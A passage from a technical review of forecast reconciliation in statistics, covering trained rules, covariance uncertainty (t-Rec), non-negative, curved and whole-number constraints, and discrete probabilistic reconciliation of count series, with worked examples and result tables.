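where d is a vector of constants and G need not satisfy GS = I. They simulate base forecasts for past dates, apply the rule, and compute the average energy score. Starting from OLS, they then adjust d and G in small steps that lower the score, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent.

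They allow this freedom because a projection usually cannot repair a badly wrong base distribution. If the true and base distributions are both normal, some choice of d and G turns the base distribution exactly into the true one, however wrong the base mean and covariance are. A projection can do this only if the base forecasts are unbiased and the base covariance matrix is close in structure to the true one. In the three-series hierarchy, the difference between the two matrices must have a rank of at most one.

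The electricity test covered 23 series of daily generation in Australia by energy source, with a small neural network for each series and 170 one-day-ahead forecasts. The table gives the average rank of each of the seven methods by energy score, where 1 would mean the best forecast every day.

| Method | Independent normal draws | Errors resampled jointly by date |
|---|---|---|
| No reconciliation | 4.54 | 3.42 |
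| Bottom-up | 4.25 | 2.95 |
| OLS | 3.08 | 2.36 |
| MinT, shrinkage | 1.94 | 3.36 |
| Trained on the energy score | 1.19 | 3.38 |

Training did best with independent normal draws, which fit these data badly because the errors are correlated and often not normal. Once the draws had realistic dependence, training was no better than leaving the forecasts alone, and plain OLS scored best. The trained rule has 360 coefficients here, 15 in d and 345 in G, and they were learned from only 56 days of scores. As with regression for point forecasts, a rule that isn't restricted to a projection needs a long record.

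### Treating W as uncertain

The scale of W matters more for distributions than for point forecasts. The usual shortcut for forecasts h periods ahead is W_h = k_hW₁, where k_h has no effect on the projection but multiplies every reconciled variance. Corani and colleagues compared k_h = 1 with k_h = h on infant mortality and tourism data, using two forecasting methods for each. Their version of MinT had better energy scores with k_h = h in all four cases, although they favour k_h = 1 for tourism in the paper's text. With k_h = h, it beat probabilistic bottom-up forecasting by 7% and 15% on tourism, but on infant mortality it was 4% better with one forecasting method and 2% worse with the other.

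Ignoring estimation error in W also tends to make forecast intervals too narrow. MinT never raises a variance, and it reduces variances by the same amount whether the base forecasts add up exactly or are off by 50.

Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, replace the single estimate with a distribution over possible matrices. Their method, t-Rec, has four steps:

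1. Choose a starting (prior) distribution for W, of a type called inverse-Wishart. Its centre comes from the errors of simple forecasts that repeat the latest value or the value from the same season a year earlier.
2. Update this distribution with the past errors of the base forecasts, which the method assumes are independent over time and normal for any given W.
3. Average the normal forecast over all the possible W. This gives a multivariate t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one.
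4. Condition it on the constraints.

The result is again a multivariate t-distribution, with a closed formula. Unlike MinT's, its spread grows with the incoherence. For the three-series hierarchy, let the base distribution have ν degrees of freedom (fewer mean heavier tails) and a scale matrix of diag(16, 4, 4). The reconciled scale matrix is then the MinT covariance multiplied by

(ν + incoherence²/24) / (ν + 1).

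With ν = 10, the squared scales are:

| Incoherence | Total, MinT | Total, t-Rec | A, MinT | A, t-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 | 4.85 | 3.33 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 3.33 | 4.29 |
| 20 | 5.33 | 12.93 | 3.33 | 8.08 |

The factor exceeds one when the incoherence is larger than its standard deviation, which is 4.9 here. This is sensible because a large incoherence suggests that W understates the errors.

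Carrara and colleagues compared t-Rec with MinT, using shrinkage for W, on one-step-ahead tourism forecasts. For monthly overnight stays in Switzerland's 26 cantons and their total, with 30 to 60 months of past data, t-Rec's 95% intervals contained the outcome 88% of the time and MinT's 83%. The table gives results for 95% intervals in two Australian hierarchies, with widths relative to those of the base forecasts' intervals.

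| Data | Past observations | Width, MinT | Width, t-Rec | Coverage, MinT | Coverage, t-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 105 series | 55 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 88% | 91% |
| Monthly, 105 series | 110 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 91% | 93% |
| Quarterly, 84 series | 25 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 86% | 91% |
| Quarterly, 84 series | 40 | 0.96 | 1.13 | 87% | 92% |

The two methods had similar squared errors, so the gain is in the intervals. Carrara and colleagues also ran t-Rec with only the most probable W instead of its whole distribution. That version had the worst scores for its distributions, so most of the gain comes from allowing for uncertainty in W rather than from estimating W better.

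The intervals still contain the true value less often than they should. One likely reason is that t-Rec learns W from errors on the fitting data, which understate real forecast errors. Averaging over W does not correct this. Carrara and colleagues also warn that the inverse-Wishart distribution can be a poor choice for very large hierarchies, and that forecasts that repeat past values may be a bad starting point for series with several overlapping seasonal patterns.

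## Non-negative, curved and whole-number targets

Projection lowers the squared error for every outcome because the coherent outcomes form a flat subspace. Many series have further constraints that change the shape of this set. Sales cannot be negative, an unemployment rate is a ratio of two other series, and a carmaker sells whole cars. A forecaster can still look for the nearest point in the new set, but whether that point lowers the squared error for every outcome depends on the set's shape.

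### Forecasts that cannot be negative

Suppose the base forecasts for Total, A and B are (10, 1, 15). A and B sum to 16, 6 more than Total, so OLS raises Total by 2 and lowers A and B by 2 each. The result, (12, −1, 13), adds up but predicts negative sales of A. *Optimal non-negative forecast reconciliation* (Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman, 2020) describes this as a serious issue for sales and tourism data, because MinT and its variants can produce negative forecasts even when no base forecast is negative.

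The remedy is to search only among coherent points without negative entries. In the example, A is then zero, so Total and B must be equal. The sum of squared distances to their base forecasts, 10 and 15, is smallest at the mean, 12.5. The nearest non-negative coherent point is therefore (12.5, 0, 12.5). Its squared distance from the base forecasts is 13.5, compared with 12 for the OLS point.

### Why the guarantee survives

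A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The non-negative coherent points form a convex set, since any weighted average of two of them is also coherent and non-negative.

Let ỹ be the nearest point of a convex set to ŷ, and let y be an outcome in the set. For any t between 0 and 1, the point ỹ + t(y − ỹ) is also in the set, and its squared distance from ŷ is

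‖ŷ − ỹ‖² − 2t(ŷ − ỹ)'M(y − ỹ) + t²‖y − ỹ‖².

If the product in the middle term were positive, a small enough t would give a point closer to ŷ than ỹ, which is impossible. So (ŷ − ỹ)'M(y − ỹ) is at most zero, and expanding ‖ŷ − y‖² gives

**‖ŷ − y‖² ≥ ‖ŷ − ỹ‖² + ‖ỹ − y‖².**

Pythagoras's equation becomes an inequality, as it did with van Erven and Cugliari's prediction intervals. Projection reduces the squared error by at least the squared distance the forecast moves. The inequality also shows that the nearest point is unique, because any other point equally close to ŷ must be at distance zero from ỹ.

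Requiring non-negative forecasts never gives a larger squared error than OLS. By Pythagoras's theorem, the non-negative coherent point nearest the base forecasts is also the one nearest the OLS forecasts, so the inequality applies to the OLS forecasts as well. The table shows this for two outcomes. The last row gives the result of setting the negative forecast to zero and adding up again.

| Forecast | Squared distance moved | Squared error, outcome (14, 2, 12) | Squared error, outcome (4, 0, 4) |
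|---|---|---|---|
| Base (10, 1, 15) | 0 | 26 | 158 |
| OLS (12, −1, 13) | 12 | 14 | 146 |
| Nearest non-negative (12.5, 0, 12.5) | 13.5 | 6.5 | 144.5 |
| Negative set to zero (13, 0, 13) | 14 | 6 | 162 |

Setting the negative forecast to zero is slightly better than the nearest point for the first outcome, but worse than the base forecasts for the second. It gives a coherent, non-negative forecast, but not the nearest one, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

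### Finding which series are zero

Minimising a squared distance subject to linear equations and inequalities is a quadratic programme. It has no closed-form solution because the forecaster doesn't know in advance which series will end up at zero. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* notes that Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman solved the problem with three standard algorithms.

The calculation is simpler if the total is fixed. *tempdisagg* (2025) describes a Python package that splits low-frequency totals, such as annual figures, into shorter periods. With equal weights, each part becomes

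max(0, ŷᵢ + λ),

where λ is the one number that makes the parts sum to the total. If Total stays at 10 and the forecasts for A and B are 1 and 15, then λ = −5 and the parts are 0 and 10. The sum of the parts never falls as λ rises, so the program can find λ by repeatedly halving an interval. When the constraints overlap, it alternates between restoring the sums and removing the negatives, with corrections that make the sequence converge to the nearest point. If no non-negative solution exists, for instance because a total is itself negative, it reports an error.

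Problem size is a greater difficulty. *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) found that three general-purpose solvers failed to converge on its data, because the forecasts differ by orders of magnitude and the solvers are sensitive to poor scaling.

This makes set-negative-to-zero, the shortcut in the last row of the table, attractive. It reconciles without the sign condition, sets negative bottom-level forecasts to zero, and sums the bottom level to get the upper levels. *Enhancements in cross-temporal forecast reconciliation, with an application to solar irradiance forecasts* (2022) found it about as accurate as an optimiser. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) used it in its experiments because the optimiser took much longer.

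The shortcut always pushes the sums upwards, because it replaces negative forecasts with zero. One small negative forecast hardly matters, but if 100 products each have a forecast of −0.1, their total rises by 10. A forecaster could instead keep the reconciled total of 12 from the example and give all of it to B. The change log of the FoReco package on R-universe lists bottom-up and top-down versions of the shortcut, as well as exact and iterative algorithms based on Girolimetto (2025), *Non-Negative Forecast Reconciliation*.

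Excluding negative forecasts usually improves accuracy only slightly. In one experiment from *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021), 114 of 132 rounds had at least one negative base forecast. Non-negative reconciliation slightly improved overall accuracy, mainly for the many bottom-level series with frequent zeros, and did not change how the methods compared with each other.

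### Constraints that curve

An unemployment rate equals 100 times the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force. Taking logarithms would make this constraint linear, but the number of unemployed people in each state must also add up to the national number, and that constraint would become non-linear. In *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025) therefore keep the original units and look for the nearest point on the curved surface where all the constraints hold.

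If g(y) = 0 expresses the constraints, the Lagrange method gives almost the same solution as before:

ỹ = ŷ − M⁻¹Jλ.

J replaces U, and its columns are the gradients of the constraints, which are perpendicular to the surface. These directions are the same everywhere for linear constraints, but on a curved surface they depend on ỹ, which is still unknown, so there is no closed-form solution. The software replaces the surface with its tangent plane at the current point, solves that linear problem, updates the point, and repeats.

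The weights matter even more here than in an ordinary hierarchy because the series have different units. Suppose the forecasts are an unemployment rate of 6%, 700 thousand unemployed and a labour force of 14,000 thousand. The last two imply a rate of 5%. With equal weights, a change of one percentage point counts as much as a change of one thousand people, so the rate falls to 5.00% and the other forecasts barely move. If the errors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.2 points, 30 thousand and 50 thousand, weighting by the inverse error variances gives a rate of 5.54%, 775 thousand unemployed and a labour force of 13,990 thousand.

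### Which side of the surface the forecast is on

A curved surface is not convex, because the straight line between two of its points usually leaves it. But if the surface is the boundary of a convex region, the guarantee partly holds. Nespoli and colleagues prove that if a single constraint defines such a surface and the forecast lies outside the region, projection reduces the squared error wherever on the surface the outcome falls. The inequality for convex sets applies here because the nearest point of the surface is also the nearest point of the region. If the forecast lies inside the region, the surface curves around it and the theorem gives no guarantee.

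For example, the heat lost in a power line is proportional to the square of the current. In suitable units, the pair (current, loss) lies on the curve loss = current², and the points above the curve form a convex region. The forecast (1, 0) lies below the curve. Projection moves it to (0.59, 0.35), which lowers the squared error by at least 0.29 for every possible outcome.

Good forecasts tend to lie on the other side of the curve, above it. Suppose the current will be 1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on which way the power flows. The loss will be 1 either way, so the best separate forecasts are the means, (0, 1). Two points on the curve, (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5), are equally near to this forecast, and both give a loss of 0.5 instead of 1. Nespoli and colleagues show that the means never lie below such a curve, because the mean of a square is never less than the square of the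 mean.

Projecting these forecasts makes them less accurate on average. If μ is the mean of the outcomes, the expected squared error of any fixed forecast z is

E‖y − z‖² = E‖y − μ‖² + ‖μ − z‖².

The second term is zero only if the forecast is the mean. In the example, projection raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1.75. This conflict cannot arise with linear constraints because the means then satisfy the constraints.

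#### Several constraints at once

When there are several constraints, Nespoli and colleagues require that each constraint has a convex region and that the move from the forecast to the surface is a combination of the inward directions with non-negative coefficients. Girolimetto and colleagues state a simpler condition, that the forecast lies outside all the regions, but this is not enough.

Three series x, y and z must satisfy x = 0 and x + y + z² = 0, and each constraint's region is the set of points where its left side is at most zero. The forecast (5, −4.5, 0) is outside both regions, and one of its two nearest coherent points is (0, −4, 2). If the outcome is (0, −16, −4), moving the forecast to that point raises the squared error from 173.25 to 180. The first constraint pulls the forecast inwards, but the second has a negative coefficient, so it pushes the forecast outwards.

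#### Guarantees for some outcomes

Without a convex region, projection can still help for outcomes near the reconciled forecast ỹ. Girolimetto and colleagues consider the plane halfway between the base forecast and ỹ, at right angles to the line joining them. Outcomes on the same side of this plane as ỹ are closer to ỹ than to the base forecast. Reconciliation therefore reduces the error for every outcome inside a ball centred on ỹ, whose radius is the distance from ỹ to the nearest point where the surface crosses the plane. The ball tends to be larger if the surface is flatter or the base forecast is farther away. In the power-line example, moving from (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.5) helps whenever the current turns out to be between −0.16 and 1.57.

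Nespoli and colleagues estimate how likely such a gain is. They draw possible outcomes from a forecast distribution, project them onto the surface, and calculate the share that are closer to the reconciled forecast than to the base forecast. The forecaster can then choose to reconcile only when this share is above a threshold. In their simulations, a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6 worked best on most surfaces, though always reconciling was close to the best policy on some. The estimate depends on the quality of the forecast distribution, and it became much less reliable on irregular surfaces when the data were noisy.

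### How often it helps

Nespoli and colleagues tested the theorems on simulated series, using forecasts from a machine-learning model based on decision trees. Whenever the conditions for a guaranteed reduction held, the error fell. But on a bowl-shaped surface, the conditions held for 10% of forecasts, and projection reduced the error for only about a third. On an exponential surface, projection reduced the error 87% of the time with little noise and 55% of the time with the most noise.

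Girolimetto and colleagues found that projection helped much more often. In their simulations, it reduced the error at least 79% of the time for a ratio. For a fourth-degree curve, it usually did so 80% to 90% of the time in the worst cases. The difference probably comes from how they made the forecasts. For the curve, they added noise to the true outcome, which moved the forecasts off the surface, and projection removed part of that noise. The model in the other simulations predicted an uncertain future, so its forecasts were close to means, which usually lie off a curved surface.

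Ratios in real data cause less trouble than these examples. If a labour force of 14 million has an uncertainty of 50 thousand, its plausible values cover such a small part of the surface that it is almost flat there. Girolimetto and colleagues tested two such systems. One contains deaths, population and mortality rates of American men, for the country and its nine census divisions. The other contains Australian employment, unemployment and unemployment rates. The table gives the typical RMSE as a multiple of the base forecasts' RMSE, so numbers below 1 are improvements.

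| Method | Mortality rates, 1 year ahead | Mortality rates, 1–10 years | All labour series, 1 month ahead | All labour series, 1–24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 0.498 | 1.003 | not possible | not possible |
| OLS | 0.478 | 0.956 | 1.026 | 1.092 |
| WLS by variance | 0.477 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| MinT, shrinkage | 0.477 | 0.923 | 0.968 | 1.013 |

Most of the large gain for mortality rates one year ahead comes from dividing the forecast deaths by the forecast population. That step alone halves the error, because the separate forecasts of the rates were poor at that horizon. Projection lowers the error by about another 4%, and by 8% over ten years.

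For the labour data, the paper says that all the methods improve on the base forecasts one month ahead, but its figures show that OLS was worse than the base forecasts overall at every horizon. Only WLS improved on them at all three reported horizons. There is no theory yet for choosing the best weights on a curved surface, since the proof for MinT relies on linear rules that keep forecasts unbiased, and projection onto a curved surface is not in general linear or unbiased.

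All of this work concerns single forecasts for each series. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* extended it to distributions in 2026.

### Fractional forecasts of whole numbers

Suppose a shop sells one unit of A with probability 0.4 each day and none otherwise, and the same is true of B, independently. The mean daily sales of the total, A and B are (0.8, 0.4, 0.4). The shop will never sell 0.4 units of A in a day, but 0.4 is still a legitimate forecast of the mean, because the mean of a whole-number quantity need not be a whole number (Zhang, Panagiotelis and Kang, 2023, *Discrete forecast reconciliation*). The forecast is also useful, since it correctly implies average sales of 12 units of A over 30 days, while a daily forecast of zero implies none.

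Ordinary projection therefore suits counts if the user needs means. The mean forecast has an expected squared error of 0.96, the sum of the three variances. Requiring whole numbers raises this to 1.52 for (1, 1, 0) and 1.92 for (0, 0, 0).

Some decisions require whole numbers. *Automobile demand forecasting* gives the examples of ordering materials, sequencing cars on a production line and promising orders to dealers. Many variants sell only a few cars a month in each market, so an error of one car can be a large share of demand.

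### Why the guarantee fails on whole numbers

Rounding each forecast separately can destroy coherence. The forecasts (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) add up, but rounding gives (1, 0, 0), which does not.

The nearest whole-number coherent points are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), both at a squared distance of 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.56. The nearest point is therefore not always unique, and distance alone doesn't determine whether to put the unit in A or B. Moving to a nearest point can also more than double the squared error. If the shop sells nothing, so that the outcome is (0, 0, 0), the squared error is 0.96 for the original forecasts and 2 for either whole-number forecast.

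The proof for convex sets fails for whole-number targets because the set of coherent points is neither flat nor convex. Its first step moves a little way from the nearest point towards the outcome and requires the new point to be in the set. Whole-number coherent points are isolated, so the set contains no points between (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), for example.

A weak bound on the error still holds for a set of any shape. The nearest point in the set is no farther from the base forecast ŷ than the outcome is, so it is at most twice as far from the outcome as ŷ is. The squared error can therefore rise at most fourfold. It rises fourfold for the forecast (0.5, 0.5, 0), which lies halfway between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), if the forecaster picks one of these points and the other occurs.

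### Rounding the bottom level, or solving an integer programme

The simplest way to get coherent whole numbers is to reconcile as usual, round the bottom-level forecasts and add them up. For (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), this gives (0, 0, 0), which is coherent but not the nearest coherent whole-number point. Rounding errors can also accumulate in the totals. If 100 products each have a forecast of 0.4, rounding turns a total of 40 into zero.

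An integer programme instead chooses all the whole numbers together. The method in *Automobile demand forecasting* chooses non-negative whole numbers for the bottom level to minimise

Σ wᵢ |ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ|,

where the sum covers every series in the hierarchy. The weight wᵢ is larger for series with smaller past percentage errors, so reliable forecasts move less. Using absolute instead of squared changes keeps the problem linear. The solver introduces a variable zᵢ for each series, requires it to be at least ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ and at least ŷᵢ − ỹᵢ, and minimises the weighted sum of these variables.

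Unequal weights can also break ties. For the forecasts (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), the programme gives the unit to whichever of A and B has the less reliable forecast. With equal weights, the choice is still arbitrary.

In the paper's example, (8.7, 1.5, 5.6) becomes (8, 2, 6). The absolute changes sum to 1.6, which equals the incoherence, so no coherent point, whole-number or not, can be reached with a smaller total change. But the example doesn't show why the method is needed, because rounding the OLS forecasts (8.17, 2.03, 6.13) also gives (8, 2, 6), as does rounding the bottom-level base forecasts and adding them up.

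The test on real data used monthly orders for one German premium car brand, with 4,386 combinations of market and product type at the bottom level. The table gives the results over one six-month period, with base forecasts from ARIMA, a standard statistical method. Each figure is the sum of absolute errors as a percentage of actual orders. The level-weighted version multiplies wᵢ by a weight for each level, with the bottom level's weight chosen using earlier data.

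| Level (number of series) | Base | Bottom-up, rounded | MinT, rounded | Integer programme | Integer programme, level-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand (1) | 26.9% | 56.2% | 39.6% | 25.8% | 31.7% |
| Market (23) | 30.4% | 71.2% | 39.3% | 30.9% | 32.7% |
| Market and product cluster (115) | 45.4% | 88.8% | 56.2% | 41.1% | 41.5% |
| Market and product line (412) | 62.5% | 92.4% | 71.9% | 62.1% | 57.1% |
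| Market and product type (4,386) | 61.6% | 57.9% | 72.1% | 71.8% | 54.5% |

The integer programme beat rounded MinT at every level, but only barely at the bottom, where its error was well above that of the base forecasts. Putting more weight on the bottom level corrected this but made the forecasts for the brand and the markets somewhat less accurate.

The advantage is smaller when large errors count more. On a scaled version of RMSE, the unweighted programme did worse at the bottom level than both rounded bottom-up and rounded MinT, with all three forecasting methods. For ARIMA, it scored 0.841, compared with 0.813 for MinT and 0.764 for bottom-up. At the higher levels it was usually better with the two statistical methods, and the results were mixed with a machine-learning model. The study rounded the bottom-up and MinT forecasts after reconciling them, so the rounded forecasts might not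 add up. It did not test rounding the bottom level first and then summing to get the higher levels.

The integer programme took seconds, while MinT with a full covariance matrix took about an hour. Integer programmes can be very slow, but in a single tree the numbers behave like a flow that divides at each branch, and the penalty for changing each series is convex. Efficient exact methods exist for such problems even when the answers must be whole numbers. Overlapping groupings do not have this structure in general, so the integer programme may be slower for them.

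## Reconciling probability distributions over counts

A whole-number forecast gives only one number for each series, but many decisions about small counts depend on probabilities. A shop owner who restocks every morning, for example, wants to know how likely the shop is to sell nothing, one unit or two. The forecaster then needs a joint distribution over whole numbers that assigns zero probability to combinations in which the parts do not sum to their totals.

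Suppose the shop sells at most one unit of A and one unit of B a day. The base forecasts give A a 0.3 probability of selling and B a 0.2 probability. A separate forecast for Total gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to sales of 0, 1 and 2. The joint base distribution treats the three series as independent. The forecasts for A and B then imply probabilities of 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06 for Total, with a mean of 0.5, which is inconsistent with the direct forecast's mean of 0.6.

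### What projection does to whole-number draws

With continuous series, the forecaster can draw from the base distribution and project every draw. In this example with counts, however, OLS turns the draw (1, 0, 0) into (0.67, 0.33, 0.33), and (0, 1, 0) into (0.33, 0.67, −0.33). Every draw that does not add up becomes fractional, because OLS changes each series by a third of the incoherence, and the incoherence of such a draw is never a multiple of 3 here. These draws make up 56% of the base distribution, and a third of them end up with negative sales of A or B.

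The projected distribution still has sensible means, (0.57, 0.33, 0.23), but its probabilities are useless for restocking. The probability that the shop sells no A falls from 70% to 34%, because only the draws that already added up keep A at exactly zero. Rounding the projected draws does not help, since it can break coherence again.

Zhang and colleagues therefore work with a list of possible points instead of a plane. The complete domain contains every combination of values the series can take separately. For the shop, Total has three possible values and A and B have two each, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 points. The coherent domain is the subset of four points that add up: (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1). A distribution over counts is coherent if the other eight points have zero probability. The base distribution gives those eight points a combined probability of 0.562.

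### Moving probability between points

Discrete Forecast Reconciliation (DFR), the method of Zhang and colleagues, moves this probability to the four coherent points. It multiplies the list of 12 base probabilities by a matrix with 4 rows and 12 columns. They call the matrix A, but it is R here because A already names a series. The entry r_kj is the share of point j's probability that moves to coherent point k. Each share lies between 0 and 1, and each column sums to 1, so the total probability does not change.

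R is not a projection in the sense of the earlier sections. It acts on 12 probabilities instead of three forecasts, and it can split one point's probability among several points, whereas a projection sends each point to only one.

The shares come from past data. For each past date, the forecaster fits the base models to the earlier observations only, forecasts that date, and records which coherent point occurred. DFR then chooses the shares that minimise the average Brier score, which for one date is

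Σ_k (Σ_j r_kj π̂_j − z_k)².

Here π̂_j is the base probability of point j, and z_k is 1 for the coherent point that occurred and 0 for the other three. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible score is 2. Like the energy score, the Brier score is proper. It is quadratic in the shares, and the conditions on the shares are linear, so standard quadratic programming solvers can find the best R.

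### Only to the nearest points

Without further limits, R could move probability from any point to any other, and the forecaster would have to estimate 48 shares even for this tiny hierarchy. To reduce that number, Zhang and colleagues borrow a rule from projection. Probability can move only to the nearest coherent points, and a point that is already coherent keeps all its probability. They measure distance with the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the series.

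On a plane, the nearest point in ordinary distance is unique. Here all eight incoherent points have ties:

| Incoherent point | Base probability | Nearest coherent points | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.120 | (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.070 | (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.030 | all four | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.224 | (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.024 | (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (2, 1, 1) | 1 |
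| (2, 0, 0) | 0.056 | all four | 2 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.024 | (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 0.014 | (1, 0, 1), (2, 1, 1) | 1 |

The point (1, 0, 0) shows why ties are so common. Subtracting 1 from Total, adding 1 to A, or adding 1 to B would each make it coherent.

The third column lists 22 destinations, so there are 22 weights to estimate from the data. Only 14 of them are free, because the weights for each point sum to 1. The probability that the shop sells nothing is 0.28 if none of the probability that could move to (0, 0, 0) goes there, and 0.78 if all of it does. The distance rule limits where probability can move, but the result depends mostly on the past data.

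Bottom-up forecasting is one of the permitted choices. It changes only Total, by exactly the incoherence, and no repair can have a smaller L1 distance. Discrete bottom-up therefore always satisfies the nearest-point rule, and DFR can never score worse than bottom-up on the data used to choose R. If DFR scores worse on new data, either the weights were fitted to noise or the series have changed.

### One small hierarchy at a time

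The number of points grows quickly with the number of parts, m. If each part can take the values 0 to D, there are (D + 1)^m coherent points, and the complete domain is mD + 1 times as large. Zhang and colleagues calculate that for the 665 products in one of their datasets, the complete domain would have 666 × 2⁶⁶⁵ points even if each product sold only 0 or 1 units.

Their stepwise version, SDFR, splits a total with m parts into m − 1 small hierarchies, each with one total and two parts. Suppose Total is the sum of A, B and C. The steps are:

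1. Combine B and C into one series, Rest, and obtain its distribution by adding up the forecasts for B and C.
2. Apply DFR to Total, A and Rest.
3. Apply DFR to Rest, B and C, with the distribution of Rest from step 2 as the forecast for the total.
4. Steps 2 and 3 now give two different distributions for Rest. Average them, and rescale both joint distributions to match the average.
5. Join the two, assuming that once Rest is known, A says nothing more about how Rest divides between B and C.

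Because of the last assumption, the stepwise version cannot represent some relationships between series. If A and B are substitutes, for example, a day with high sales of A should make sales of B less likely and leave C unaffected. The result also depends on the order of the series, so Zhang and colleagues recommend averaging over several random orders.

### How much of the gain comes from coherence

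Zhang and colleagues ran two simulations and two tests on real data:

- **Two binary series and their total.** Each series is 1 when a hidden variable is above zero, and the hidden variables are correlated. In each of 1,000 runs, DFR learned from 300 one-step forecasts and faced 30 new ones.
- **Seven days and a week.** Each day is 0 or 1, with a weekly pattern. This test also has 1,000 runs and uses SDFR.
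- **Crime in Washington, D.C.** The series are weekly crime counts in 231 census tracts, with the total for each four-week period. Weekly counts above 2 are rare, and the study sets them to 2.
- **Walmart sales.** The data come from the M5 forecasting competition. There are 665 hierarchies, each consisting of one slow-selling product in the stores of one state and the state total. SDFR learned from 730 days and faced 28 new ones.

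The table gives the Brier score, multiplied by 100, for the joint distribution of the whole hierarchy. "Past frequencies" means setting the probability of each coherent point to the proportion of times it has occurred, without a model.

| Test | Base | Discrete bottom-up | Discrete top-down | DFR or SDFR | Past frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two binary series | 88.65 | 71.23 | 72.00 | 69.60 | 72.90 |
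| Days and week | 99.54 | 97.77 | 99.36 | 97.74 | 99.12 |
| Washington crime | 73.73 | 67.75 | 68.18 | 67.85 | 68.69 |
| Walmart sales | 62.74 | 55.87 | 56.02 | 55.63 | 55.64 |

Bottom-up forecasting, which learns nothing from past errors, achieves 91% to 100% of the seemingly large improvements over the base forecasts. The base distribution scores badly because it spreads probability over impossible points. In the shop example, if nothing sells, the base distribution has a Brier score of 0.61, compared with 0.27 for the bottom-up distribution built from the same forecasts for A and B.

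The learned weights improve the scores only slightly. The gain is clearest in the first simulation, where DFR scores 2.3% better than bottom-up. The base forecasts there treat A and B as independent although they tend to sell together, and this matters most for Total. DFR lowered the score for Total from 67.07 to 64.57 but slightly worsened the forecasts for A and B (46.78 against 46.52, and 47.32 against 46.87).

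On the crime data, DFR did slightly worse than bottom-up on the whole hierarchy, though the difference was not statistically significant. DFR can reproduce bottom-up, so it probably did worse because nine years of weekly data are too few to estimate the hierarchy's 9,342 weights. On the Walmart data, SDFR beat past frequencies by only 0.01, so the forecasting models had gained almost nothing from the order of past sales beyond what the frequencies already contained. In the seven-day simulation, the order in which SDFR processes the series affected its accuracy. SDFR improved the forecasts for the last four days but slightly worsened those for the first three, which it adjusts most often.

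Training time rises steeply with the size of the hierarchy. The times below are for one training run on the largest hierarchy in each test, using a desktop computer.

| Test | Parts | Largest value of a part | Coherent points | All points | Weights | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two binary series (DFR) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 0.1 |
| Days and week (SDFR) | 7 | 1 | 128 | 1,024 | 1,312 | 1.6 |
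| Washington crime (DFR) | 4 | 2 | 81 | 729 | 9,342 | 311 |
| Walmart sales (SDFR) | 4 | 4 | 625 | 10,625 | 25,420 | 1,558 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend the method only for small and moderate hierarchies with low counts.

### Conditioning on the coherent points

Conditioning, the other approach described earlier, needs no training. It is simpler with counts than with continuous series, because the coherent points have positive probability of their own. The forecaster only has to rescale those probabilities so that they sum to one. For the shop:

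| Coherent point | Base probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.280 | 0.639 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 | 0.219 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 | 0.128 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Sum | 0.438 | 1 |

Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu (2022), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series*, derive the same rule from the Bayesian update described earlier, which multiplies the probability of each pair (A, B) by the forecast probability of its sum. In a larger hierarchy, they repeat this step for each sum. The order does not matter if the forecasts for the sums are independent of one another given the past data.

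In a small hierarchy, the forecaster can list all the points, as above. In larger ones, or when counts have no upper limit, the forecaster has to sample. Corani and colleagues used a Markov chain, which moves among the possible values and visits each in proportion to its reconciled probability. It took two to three minutes on a laptop for a year of monthly data and its 16 sums. The importance sampling described earlier for continuous distributions also works for counts. Zambon, Agosto and colleagues (2023) used it in *Properties of the reconciled distributions for Gaussian and count forecasts* to reconcile a total and five parts in under a tenth of a second, with 100,000 draws.

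### Forecasts that pull each other towards zero

The reconciled mean of Total in the shop is 0.219 + 0.128 + 2 × 0.014 = 0.37. This is below both the 0.5 that the forecasts for A and B imply and the 0.6 of the direct forecast. A projection with diagonal weights always puts Total between those two values. With weights from the variances of the three forecasts (0.44, 0.21 and 0.16), it gives 0.55.

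This happens because conditioning multiplies two distributions for Total, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.56, 0.38, 0.06). Both put the most probability on zero, so their normalised product puts even more there. Zambon and colleagues call this the concordant-shift effect and trace it to skewness. Distributions over low counts have a long right tail, and conditioning shortens it, which lowers the mean.

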